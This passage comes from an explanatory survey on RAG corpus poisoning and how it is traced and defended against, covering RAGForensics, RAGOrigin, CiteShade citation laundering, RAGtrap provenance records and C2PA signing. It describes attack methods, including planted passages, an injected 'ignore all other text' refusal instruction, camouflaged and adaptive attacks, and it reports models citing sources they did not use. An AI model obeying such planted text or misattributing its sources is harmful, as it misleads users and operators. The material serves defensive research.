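The system sets aside every passage that gets a yes and retrieves the top K again from what remains. It stops when it has found K harmless passages. Suppose K is 5 and the attacker has planted four passages (P1 to P4) among harmless ones (H1, H2 and so on).

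| Round | Top five passages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1, P2, H1, P3, H2 | P1, P2, P3 |
| 2 | H1, H2, P4, H3, H4 | P4 |
| 3 | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5 | None |

The amount of work depends on how many planted passages rank highly, not on the size of the corpus. A fifth planted passage ranked below H5 would stay in the corpus. It could no longer affect the answer to this question, but a differently worded question might retrieve it.

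Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on the three question collections used for PoisonedRAG. The attacks were PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever, PoisonedRAG without it, and a variant that replaces the false statement with an instruction to give the attacker's answer. For each combination of attack and collection, they gathered 50 successful attacks, with five planted passages per question. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and judged the passages.

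In all nine combinations, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. A simpler method, asking the answering model which passages it used, missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's passages.

The choice of judge affects these figures. When GPT-4o replaced the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the share of missed passages rose to 7.6% in one combination, and accuracy fell to 95.4%.

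Zhang and colleagues also tested RAGForensics against an attacker who knows how it works. In one test, each planted passage ended with a sentence claiming that the passage would lead the model to the correct answer. In another, the attacker put the correct answer inside the passage to make it look harmless. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of these passages.

Removing the flagged passages stopped the attacks completely on two of the collections and left success rates of 6% to 12% on the third. Even then, the system answered only 40% to 56% of the questions correctly on the two Wikipedia collections, and 80% to 84% on the web collection. Some of the remaining responses may have been admissions that the model did not know, because it was instructed to say so when the passages contained no answer.

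As a remedy, they added a passage with the correct answer, enclosed it in a special marker and instructed the model to prefer marked text. This raised the share of correct answers to between 96% and 100%, but the operator has to find the correct answer first.

### An attack that the judge overlooks

Some attackers want a system to refuse to answer. One planted passage contains the question of how elephants are connected to "Gajabrishta", followed by an instruction for the model to ignore all other text and reply only that it cannot provide false or misleading information. When a user asks the same question, the model gives that refusal.

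RAGForensics handles this poorly. Its judge linked the passage to the refusal but labelled the passage harmless, on the grounds that it merely restated the question and that the reply was a standard disclaimer.

Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, report this example in *Who Taught the Lie?*, which introduces RAGOrigin. They tested RAGForensics against four refusal attacks on five collections of questions, and it missed 36% to 88% of the planted passages. After they deleted every passage it flagged, the attacks still succeeded on 55% to 97% of the questions.

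### Scoring passages against one another

RAGOrigin draws up a shortlist of passages and scores each one on how well it meets the retrieval and generation conditions that PoisonedRAG relies on. It then compares the scores, rather than asking a model for a verdict on each passage.

To make the shortlist, RAGOrigin ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and works down the ranking in groups of K passages. It gives the language model one group at a time, together with the question. Another model checks whether the new answer means the same as the reported one, since the wording may vary. The search stops after i groups when

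number of groups that reproduce the reported answer = i / 2.

The first group normally reproduces the answer, because it usually contains the same passages that produced it. Suppose the second group also reproduces it, but the third and fourth do not. The search then stops, because only half of the four groups have reproduced the answer. With five passages per group, the shortlist contains 20 passages.

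The rule includes groups that no longer produce the false answer so that the system has harmless passages for comparison. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the shortlist to the top five, the system missed up to 80% of the planted passages, depending on the attack. This is probably because all five were often planted, and the method's last stage always divides the shortlist into two groups.

Each passage u on the shortlist gets three scores:

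- **Embedding similarity, ES(u),** is the similarity score that the system's own retriever gives the passage for the question.
- **Semantic correlation, SC(u),** is how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the passage. It serves as a check on the retriever, which sometimes ranks irrelevant text highly.
- **Generation influence, GC(u),** is how likely the same small model is to produce the reported answer after reading the passage and the question.

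For a question q and a reported answer made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the third score is the average log probability

GC(u) = (1/n) × Σ log P(aⱼ | u, q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

SC(u) is the same kind of average, taken over the tokens of the question.

The scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin standardises each one. It subtracts the average for the shortlist and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. If Z marks a standardised score, the responsibility score is

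RS(u) = (Z_ES(u) + Z_SC(u) + Z_GC(u)) / 3.

Suppose the crawler in the pump manufacturer's case had collected the planted page and a trade newsletter whose editor believed the story, as well as the aggregator's copy. These are invented standardised scores for five of the ten passages on the shortlist.

| Passage | Similarity | Predicts the question | Predicts "bankrupt" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
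| Planted page | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Aggregator's copy | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Trade newsletter | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Company's annual report | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Guide to pump maintenance | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

The last stage uses k-means clustering to divide the passages into two groups so that the scores in each group lie as close as possible to the group's average. RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average. Of these five passages, it would flag the planted page, the aggregator's copy and the newsletter. The operator does not have to choose a threshold or know how many passages the attacker planted.

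### Accuracy on the test collections

The main tests of RAGOrigin covered nine attacks on five collections of questions, with 100 successful attacks for each combination and again five planted passages per question. Accuracy was at least 97%, the false positive rate was at most 3%, and the share of missed passages rounded to zero in every test, including those with the refusal attacks that had defeated RAGForensics. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged passages, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of the questions.

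All three scores contributed to this. When the system used only one of them, it wrongly flagged up to 15% of the harmless passages, depending on the attack.

The results hardly changed in further experiments, which brought the total to 15 attacks and seven datasets, including a combined corpus of 16.7 million texts and a set of questions that call for long explanations. RAGOrigin also worked when users worded their questions differently from the attacker, when they reported the false answer in their own words, and when the operator had added ten relevant texts per question since the incident. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

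The percentages describe shortlists in which planted passages were common, not whole corpora. On the smallest corpus, a comparison method that looks for unnatural text missed every planted passage and wrongly flagged almost no harmless ones, yet it still classified 50% to 64% of passages correctly. Planted passages must therefore have made up 36% to 50% of the passages it classified.

Planted passages are easier to tell apart from harmless ones when they make up a high share of the passages. RAGForensics was tested with 5 to 40 planted passages per question, and one experiment with RAGOrigin used 5 to 50. Zhurekbay and colleagues limited their attackers to one. RAGOrigin might have more trouble isolating a single planted passage, because its clustering could group it with harmless passages that closely match the question.

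A shortlist produces far fewer false alarms than a network monitor can. At a false positive rate of 3%, a shortlist with 20 harmless passages would produce 0.6 false alarms on average, few enough for a person to check easily.

Other researchers have also tested both systems. In *RAGtrap*, a paper about recording the source of each passage at ingestion, Kapelinski and Kreutz ran them for comparison, using a much smaller language model of about 3 billion parameters. They used the top ten passages for each of 100 questions. Of these 1,000 passages, 500 were planted and 500 were harmless.

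| System | Planted passages found | Harmless passages wrongly flagged | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 96% | 13% | 1.7 seconds |
| RAGOrigin | 100% | 1% | 0.06 seconds |

RAGForensics depends more on the quality of its model, since the judge has to reason about each passage. Its false positive rate of 13% means that it flagged about 65 of the 500 harmless passages, so if an operator had deleted every flagged passage, roughly one in eight of those deleted would have been harmless. The run was independent, but the retrieved passages and their labels came from RAGOrigin's developers, and the only attack was PoisonedRAG.

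### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows how RAGOrigin works can try to lower a planted passage's scores. Zhang and colleagues tested three additions to the passage: a harmless text on the same subject, a planted text aimed at a different question, and a string of characters optimised to reduce the second and third scores. They did not try to reduce the first score, because a passage that is less similar to the question is also less likely to be retrieved. On the smallest corpus, accuracy stayed at 97% or above for all nine attacks, and RAGOrigin missed almost no planted passages.

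They also tested pairs of passages that cause harm only together. In their example, one passage includes Apple's chief executive for 2024, a false one for 2026, and a statement that the current year is 2024. The other contains an instruction to answer only for 2026. Neither passage alone would produce the false answer, so the third score should be of little use. RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of them.

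Each passage began with the attacker's question, which makes this result less surprising. The first two scores measure closeness to the question, so text that repeats it word for word will score well on both.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed an attack without this giveaway. They have a language model write harmless and false texts about the question, cut them into pieces and join each false piece to a harmless one. They then replace words in the harmless pieces so that the vectors of the planted passages do not form a tight cluster. They use a filter to favor replacements that keep the text readable, but with limited success. One resulting passage credits a musician with an "outstanding instrumental role on Snapchat County scene".

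Jung and colleagues planted ten such passages per question and tested them against seven defences. One defence discards passages that contain nearly the same wording as the question. Against it, earlier attacks succeeded on fewer than 12% of questions, while CamoDocs succeeded on 26% to 78%, depending on the collection and the model. On one of the Wikipedia collections, CamoDocs had an average success rate across the seven defences of 62% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

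None of the seven defences traces an answer back to its passages, so these figures do not show how RAGForensics or RAGOrigin would perform. The camouflage would probably lower RAGOrigin's first two scores, but not too far, because the retriever still has to select the passage. The third score should stay high, because the false piece still has to make the model give the attacker's answer. For RAGForensics, the closest evidence is the test with correct answers hidden in the planted passages, where it did well.

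Leaving out the question also makes the attack succeed less often. On the web collection, CamoDocs succeeded on only about 25% of questions on average. When Jung and colleagues put the question back at the start of each passage, the average roughly doubled, even though the wording filter then caught most of the passages.

### Errors without a culprit, and attacks without an error

Both tracing systems need somebody to notice and report a false answer, and both assume that an attacker wanted that particular answer. If planted passages merely confuse the model into giving a different wrong answer each time, the reported answer has no clear link to any of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that they have not solved this case.

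Language models also give many wrong answers without being attacked. With RAGForensics, the operator checks for this by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer stays the same, the passages did not cause it. With RAGOrigin, the operator asks the model the question without any passages and checks whether it gives the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues report that this check identified 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack.

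Neither check can distinguish a planted falsehood from an honest mistake in the corpus. Suppose an old article correctly reported that the pump manufacturer had filed for bankruptcy, and the company has since recovered. Both checks would flag the article, because the model would not call the company bankrupt without it and the error would disappear once the operator deleted it.

Attackers can also misuse the reporting button. If someone reports a true answer as false, the system will look for the passages that support that answer, and an operator who deletes whatever it flags will damage the corpus. RAGOrigin is especially vulnerable because its clustering always labels one of the two groups as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check both the report and the result.

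Answers to controversial questions may contain no error to report. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added factually grounded arguments for only one side to a corpus covering 210 such questions. When the additions made up an average of 19% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models they tested shifted towards that side. Adding more documents produced a larger shift.

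Every statement in such an answer may be true, so a reader has little reason to complain. If someone did report the answer as biased, RAGForensics would check whether each passage encourages that answer. It would correctly flag every passage that argues the favoured side, including those in the corpus long before the attack. The harm comes from the proportion of passages on each side, which no single passage determines.

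Yang and colleagues therefore balance the passages the model receives instead of trying to find the added documents. Their software selects two supporting passages, two opposing ones and a neutral one, and gives them to the model with an instruction to avoid bias. On a scale from −1 (every answer opposes) to +1 (every answer supports), this moved the average answer closer to zero by 0.11 to 0.35.

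### Planted originals and honest copies

"Caused" can mean that a passage was necessary for the false answer, so that removing it changes the answer, or that it was sufficient to produce the answer by itself. If the planted page, the aggregator's copy and the newsletter all reach the model, none of them is necessary, because the model would still answer "bankrupt" if any one were removed.

This may help to explain the poor results of AttriBoT, which estimates how much an answer depends on each passage by approximating the effect of leaving that passage out. Zhang and colleagues tested it with several planted passages per question and found that it missed between 33% and 52% of them, which they attribute to its reliance on a single measure.

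RAGForensics and RAGOrigin avoid the problem by considering each passage separately. This is the right approach for an operator cleaning up the corpus, who has to remove all three passages, but it means that neither system can tell them apart. The judge in RAGForensics would return "yes" for each. RAGOrigin might score the planted page higher than the newsletter, as in the invented figures above, but only because the page's wording is closer to the question. The newsletter could score higher if its headline matched the question better. The scores contain no information about who wrote a passage, when it appeared or what it was copied from.

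The experiments could not reveal this weakness. In every test, the researchers put their own planted passages straight into the corpus, so the attacker had written every passage that spread the false claim, and no forum users or aggregators had repeated it.

If the test included republishers, it would be unclear how to score the results. Flagging the newsletter would be a false positive if it counts as harmless because its editor meant well, but correct if it counts as poisoned because it spreads the attacker's claim. Both systems would probably flag it often. The published accuracy figures don't depend on this choice, but an operator who has just found the newsletter in the corpus has to make it before deciding whether to delete one passage or block the publisher.

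## Can an answer cite a source that did not cause it?

Many RAG systems generate citations along with their answers, and a cited page may have had no effect on what the model wrote. An operator who investigates the false report of the pump manufacturer's bankruptcy by opening the cited page may therefore be looking at the wrong source.

### How a citation gets into an answer

*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes two common designs for adding citations. In the more common one, the system numbers the retrieved passages, and the model writes a passage's number after a statement just as it writes any other word. In the other, a separate step adds citations once the answer is complete. Neither design requires the cited passage to be the one that determined the statement.

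Google's search feature links segments of an answer to web sources so that developers can display citations. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers, Claude's citation feature guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer leads to a document that the model received, but the model may not have used that document.

The layout of a page can affect how often a model cites it. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, collected 113 pairs of search results in which both pages appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair as continuous prose and again with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same and leaving the rest of GPT-5.4's input unchanged. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer, but it was not clearly more likely to be cited at least once. When they ran the model again on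 identical input, whether it cited the page changed in 15% of cases.

Pages that an answer does not cite may matter too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by more than 600 users and reran 1,000 of the prompts under controlled conditions. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in an answer had support only in search results that the answer did not cite. This comparison of texts does not prove that the uncited pages caused those claims, but an investigator who opened only the cited pages would miss the uncited ones.

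### Support and cause

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if, in addition, the document was retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement.

When asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that says the same. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model did not take the answer from the page. The reader cannot detect this, because the model would have produced the same text if it had.

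Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model trained for RAG, cites sources that did not cause its answers. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, added them to other documents without any context, and asked the same questions again. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered document when it was chosen at random, and 57% did when the model had earlier judged the document relevant but not cited it. The researchers conclude that the model often cites by matching words. Their percentages do not show how common this is in ordinary use, because they planted the phrases to provoke it.

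*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) supports this with evidence from inside a model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which parts of the model affected whether it cited the document. Citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Strengthening the parts they had identified by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the accuracy of the answers.

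Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing and answering may be separate processes that run in parallel. However, they did not trace how the model produces the answer. All their tests used the same small model, and most used a single document.

### Answers from memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from training even when given relevant passages. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on its training.

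In one case, researchers changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977 and cited three of the retrieved passages.

The test covered six models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using 800 questions for each. Of the claims it could classify, between 1.2% and 15.7% came from the model's memory, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

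The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The main test moved dates by 18 to 40 years, and a model may reject a date that far off because it is implausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. An earlier version of the test mistakenly left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

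The test also creates a conflict between the passages and the answer the model would give without them, which is often absent in practice. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without passages, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. When passages agree with the answer a model would give without them, this test cannot show whether the model used them.

A citation to a page the model didn't use gives the operator a false lead. If the model learned of the supposed bankruptcy in training, deleting the cited page would not correct the answer.

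### Citation laundering

Nobody was trying to mislead the reader in those cases. In Guo's CiteShade attack, the attacker tries to make the system give a chosen wrong answer and cite a chosen trusted source for it. Guo calls this citation laundering.

Suppose the system retrieves the planted page along with the pump manufacturer's annual report and a stock exchange notice, which both show that the company is still trading. The attack succeeds if the system answers that the company is bankrupt and cites the annual report. The citation then leads to a report that never contained the false claim, much as a false source address leads to an uninvolved machine.

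The attacker controls one of three sources and cannot alter the other two sources, the question, or the model. The planted source must meet PoisonedRAG's retrieval and generation conditions. It must also meet a third, the citation condition, which is that the model attaches the trusted source's label to the false claim.

To find out which source determined an answer, Guo removes each one in turn and measures how much the model's probabilities change. For a question Q and a set of sources S, the influence of source Sᵢ is

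Δᵢ = KL( p(· | Q, S) ‖ p(· | Q, S without Sᵢ) ).

Here p gives the probability of each possible continuation of the answer, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Guo sums these values over the whole answer, excluding the citation labels.

These invented figures show the calculation for an answer with only two possible values, "bankrupt" and "trading".

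| Sources the model receives | "Bankrupt" | "Trading" | Influence of the removed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 10% | – |
| Without the planted page | 5% | 95% | 2.38 |
| Without the annual report | 92% | 8% | 0.003 |
| Without the stock exchange notice | 91% | 9% | 0.001 |

The planted page clearly determined the answer, whichever source the model cites. Under Guo's full definition, citation laundering has occurred if all of the following are true:

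- The system gives the attacker's wrong answer.
- It cites the chosen trusted source.
- That source does not support the wrong answer.
- The attacker's source has more influence than any other.

### How often the attack worked

Guo tested several versions of the attack on six small open-weight models. The main version contains no instructions to the model. Under this version, the reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 68 of 100 questions, up from 1 without the attack. Only 13 of the 100 answers were wrong and also cited the chosen source, and only 5 of those passed the influence test.

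In seven of the other eight cases, the trusted source had the most influence. This can happen because the measure covers every word of the answer. A model might take the company's history from the annual report and the bankruptcy from the planted page, with the history taking up more of the answer.

A narrower measure is how much removing a source lowers the probability of the wrong answer. It identified the attacker's source in every case examined, across five simpler versions of the attack with 20 successful cases each, but Guo does not report it for the main attack.

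The next table shows the main version's results on one of two question collections, with 100 questions per model.

| Model | Cites the trusted source without an attack | Wrong answers under attack | Wrong answers that cite the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
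| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

The table only partly supports Guo's conclusion that models which cite more readily are more vulnerable. A model that almost never cites cannot launder a citation, but Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source often and was still much harder to exploit than Gemma-4-E4B.

Gemma-4-E4B also had the highest rate in the study, 84%, but in a version of the attack that explicitly told the model what to answer and which source to cite. Neither this figure nor the last column of the table includes the influence test.

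The experiments also favoured the attacker in some ways. Without an attack, the reference model cited the second source it received in 25% of answers and the first in 6%. Guo put the trusted source second, although the attacker is not supposed to control the order. With the trusted source first, the simpler versions of the attack produced at most 6 laundered citations in 100, compared with up to 13 when it came second. In a separate test of retrieval, the planted text reached the top five results for 97% of questions, but the corpus had only about 500 documents.

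### What a support check can reveal

The standard citation check is whether the cited source supports the claim. An accurate check should catch citation laundering, because the trusted source by definition does not support the wrong answer. The model Guo used as a checker rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers in the main attack. But it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack, often because of sentences that named a source but made no claim to check.

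Even a perfect check would not show the operator which source to remove. In the pump manufacturer's case, it would establish that the annual report does not mention a bankruptcy, but it would not identify the planted page.

A support check can't detect when a model answers from memory and cites a page that agrees, because the page does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues tried a standard automated checker on their six models and found that it was no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

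They attribute this to the model's tendency to choose citations that agree with its answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they had removed the original value from every passage. No passage still supported the claims from memory, so an accurate checker would have rejected them. The checker evidently also failed to detect changed dates.

### Removing sources to find the cause

Guo proposes a defence that uses the influence measure. It reruns the model with each source removed in turn and flags the answer if the cited source is not the most influential. It then removes the most influential source and generates a new answer. With three sources, the check takes four runs of the model instead of one.

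Against the main attack on the reference model, the defence caught 6 of the 13 laundered answers (46%), reducing their number from 13 to 7 in 100, with a false positive rate of 15% among answers with citations. It could not flag the other seven because the trusted source had the most influence on them, so its rule treated their citations as honest. It did better against the version of the attack with explicit instructions, catching 77% of laundered answers with a false positive rate of 6%.

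The defence depends on a model normally citing its most influential source. On the second question collection, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini often did not. The same rule had false positive rates of 28% to 45% on such models, and with a threshold lenient enough to avoid this, it caught no laundering. Guo also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and made the trusted source contribute more to the answer. Laundered answers on the reference model rose from 13 to 21 in 100, and 12 remained after the defence ran.

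Removal has a more general weakness as a way to find where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues used it to tell whether claims came from the model's memory or from the passages, and on some models it did only slightly better than chance. They point out that removal measures how much a passage contributes to an answer. That can be very little if the same information is also in another passage, as with the several passages that repeat the bankruptcy claim, or in the model's memory. Guo's tests mostly avoided this problem because normally only one of the three sources contained the false claim.

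## What does a record made at ingestion reveal about a passage's origin?

When a system ingests a passage, it can store a provenance record of where and when it obtained the passage and who supplied it. This record can help an operator find out where a suspicious passage came from.

### What RAGtrap stores

RAGtrap, Kapelinski and Kreutz's system, adds a step between the document loader and the database. For each passage, it creates a record with the page's address, a source identity, the time, the results of any automatic checks for poisoning, and a hash.

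The source identity is a stable name for the party that supplied the text. Two pages on one website have different addresses but the same source identity. The hash is a short fingerprint of the passage. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one character changes the hash.

RAGtrap then signs the record with the operator's private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the record since. If someone attached a valid record to a different passage, the hash would not match. The signature is the operator's, so it does not show that the website has confirmed the record. An intruder who stole the key could also sign false records.

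Two indices make the records searchable:

- The content-hash index lists the passages that have a given hash. An operator with a suspicious text can use it to find out who supplied that text.
- The source index lists every passage from a given source. An operator who learns that a source is compromised can use it to delete everything the source supplied, and RAGtrap then refuses new text from that source.

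Each record takes up 575 bytes, so the records for a million passages take up 575 megabytes. A single processor thread can sign about 18,000 passages per second.

### Looking up a supplier

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested RAGtrap's lookup on the same 1,000 passages they gave RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. It needed no language model and took 78.7 microseconds per passage, about 800 times faster than RAGOrigin. But RAGtrap only retrieves a stored name, so RAGOrigin or a person would still have to identify the suspicious passage first.

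The passages came without source information, so Kapelinski and Kreutz invented sources for them. They attributed all 500 planted passages to one attacker and the harmless passages to other sources. The test therefore shows how well RAGtrap retrieves a label, but not how often a loader would record the right label on the real web.

RAGtrap found the source of 99% of the planted passages. When the researchers altered 30% of the texts before looking them up, it found the source of 69%, and when they altered half, it found the source of 50%. These figures follow almost directly from the design, since any alteration changes the hash and 70% of 99% is 69%. RAGtrap never returned a wrong source, because it names a source only when the match is exact and all matching records have the same source.

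### Altered text and shared text

An attacker cannot defeat the lookup by editing the web page later, because the stored passage does not change. The lookup fails when the investigator's copy differs slightly from the stored passage, as it may if it was copied from a log of answers, reformatted by another program after retrieval, or downloaded again from the website. Kapelinski and Kreutz recommend logging the identifiers of the passages used for each answer. The operator can then read the stored passage, and its hash will match.

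Identical text from two sources is harder to handle. In the first test, the lookup missed five planted passages because the corpus also contained identical text under a harmless source. Such duplicates may be more common on the open web, where many sites reprint press releases and agency reports word for word. If the crawler had collected both the planted page about the pump manufacturer and an exact copy on the aggregator's site, the lookup might return nothing, although the operator would benefit from seeing both sources.

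An operator who had logged the passage's identifier could read that passage's own record. A modified lookup could also list both sources with the times the crawler collected them. However, the crawler may well have visited a busy aggregator before an obscure planted page.

If the aggregator had changed one word, or the software had split the two pages at different points, the hashes would differ. RAGtrap would still return the correct supplier for each passage, but nothing would connect the two passages. Kapelinski and Kreutz leave matching near-duplicates to future work.

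### Removing everything from one source

To test removal, Kapelinski and Kreutz created 206 documents, each containing harmless Wikipedia passages and three planted ones. Deleting every document that contained a planted passage removed 1,290 passages, of which 672 (52%) were harmless. Removal by source deleted all 618 planted passages and no harmless ones. When each document contained only one planted passage, 77% of the passages removed by document deletion were harmless.

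Removal by source did so well because the researchers had assigned only planted passages to the invented attacker, and RAGtrap could distinguish these from the other passages in the same document. On a real forum page, a loader could do this only if it recorded each contributor separately. If it used the forum's domain name as the source identity, every passage on the page would have the same identity.

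Removal by source also deletes too much when the source is a republisher. Suppose the aggregator had supplied 2,000 passages, and only one of them repeated the bankruptcy claim. Deleting them all would remove 1,999 harmless passages. If the operator deleted only the passage with the claim, the next crawl could bring it back.

### A correct record of a republisher

With RAGtrap in place, the record for the passage about the pump manufacturer might look like this. The fields follow an example that Kapelinski and Kreutz published, but the values are invented.

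| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Passage | Third passage of document 42 |
| Address | The aggregator's page about the manufacturer |
| Source identity | The aggregator's domain name |
| Hash | 82604b5b… |
| Automatic checks | Harmless |
| Time | 4 August 2026, 05:38 |
| Signed by | The operator |

Every field about the source is correct, but the record contains nothing about the forum post or the planted page, because the crawler took the text from the aggregator. The signature protects the recorded information, but it can't add earlier sources that the operator didn't know about.

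### When the publisher signs the text

A publisher could also sign its documents before anyone collects them. The operator could then reject documents that are unsigned or signed by an unknown publisher. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) uses this approach for government systems that answer questions on topics such as taxes and benefits.

The paper's first version, from April 2026, differs from the current one. According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, it combined signed documents with a ranking that favoured trusted sources and a check for contradictions between them. Five kinds of attacker never succeeded, but 17.5% of attacks succeeded when an insider edited a document already in the corpus.

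The current version focuses on false numbers and keeps signatures only to block outsiders. Patil points out that an insider with a valid key can change a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 and sign the altered document, and the signature check will accept it. The check would also accept a planted text that a trusted site had copied, because the site's staff would sign it in good faith.

RAGShield therefore also extracts the numbers from each document and compares them with the same numbers elsewhere. Patil made 430 altered passages from US tax publications, and RAGShield detected all of them. A check that compared the passages' vectors missed 82%, because vectors mainly reflect the subject of a text. In one example, $15,000 was changed to $65,000, and the altered passage still had a similarity of 0.9998 to the original.

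These results come from favourable conditions. Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, so RAGShield always had something to compare. Of the 199 distinct figures in the collection, 86 met that condition. The test for false alarms used 100 Wikipedia passages in which the software found no government figures, so the comparison never ran.

The comparison also fails if most of the sources are wrong. Patil treats sources as independent if a figure reached them through different publication channels, even if it came from one decision. That is reasonable for a tax deduction, which has a single official origin. In the pump manufacturer example, the forum, the aggregator and a newsletter could count as three independent sources for one invented claim under the same rule.

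### Credentials that list earlier versions

A more general standard for signed content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its "content credentials" are signed data that can show who produced a file, when, and with which tools.

Credentials could in principle trace a passage back beyond its republisher. The C2PA implementation guidance explains that a credential can list "ingredients", the earlier works that went into a new one, and each ingredient can have its own credentials. If everyone who passed on the bankruptcy claim had listed their source as an ingredient, the operator could follow the credentials from the aggregator through the forum to the planted page.

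This works only if every republisher keeps the earlier credentials. The guidance discourages replacing them, but allows for publishers that want to leave only their own details. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, recommends that for now news publishers remove all earlier credentials before publication and add new ones, a practice it calls "clean slate stamping". This is meant to protect sources and staff, since credentials may include the time and place of a recording and the tools for removing such details selectively are not yet widespread. A reader who follows the signatures can then trace the material no further back than the publisher.

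C2PA's guidance says a creator can store a copy of a work's credentials in a repository, with a fingerprint of the work, so that they can be recovered if lost. In the guidance's example, someone removes the credentials from an old video of civil unrest and signs it as new. A news producer searches for the fingerprint, finds the original credentials with an earlier date, and decides not to trust the video. This helps when the original creator wanted credit for the work, but the author of a planted text has no reason to store a copy of its credentials.

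Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA hides the credentials for plain text in invisible characters, using 256 of them to represent the possible values of a byte. The credentials can therefore survive copying and pasting, but Constable and Hadley object that using the characters this way breaks the rules of the Unicode Standard, which defines how computers represent text.

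According to the documentation for the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text* on docs.rs, the method is only for cases where no other is feasible, web pages have a separate method, and the hash covers the visible text. A forum user who rewrote the claim would therefore produce text that no longer matched the hash. Even an unchanged document would stop matching once a RAG system split it into passages, so the operator would have to check the credentials before splitting and save the result in the provenance record.

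A file can have valid credentials and still contain a false claim. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA's only two security claims are that software can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file. If a respected news site copied the bankruptcy claim and signed its article, the article would pass both checks.

### How much of the web is signed?

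Nobody seems to have measured what share of web text carries a signature. The nearest figure is for images on news sites. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a page that tracks the use of these credentials, had found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. Two no longer passed validation, one because the image had changed after signing and the other because the certificate had expired.

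The share for text is probably even lower, because most early uses of the standard involved images. IPTC's list of current users includes camera makers, AI companies and a French broadcaster that signs its daily news videos, but no publisher that signs its articles. An operator who accepted only signed text from the open web would have very little to put in the corpus.

### Ranking passages by their source

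An operator who has to accept unsigned pages can still use the recorded source to give some of them less weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version of this. They multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight λ for its type of source:

score = similarity × λ.

The weights were chosen by judgement, including 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for an organisation's reports and 0.40 for text written by users. Here is how three passages about the pump manufacturer would score, using similarity values invented for this example.

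| Passage | Similarity | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post claiming bankruptcy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Company's annual report | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| News site's copy of the forum post | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The weights rank the forum post below the annual report, as intended, but once a news site copies the post, the same claim ranks above the report.

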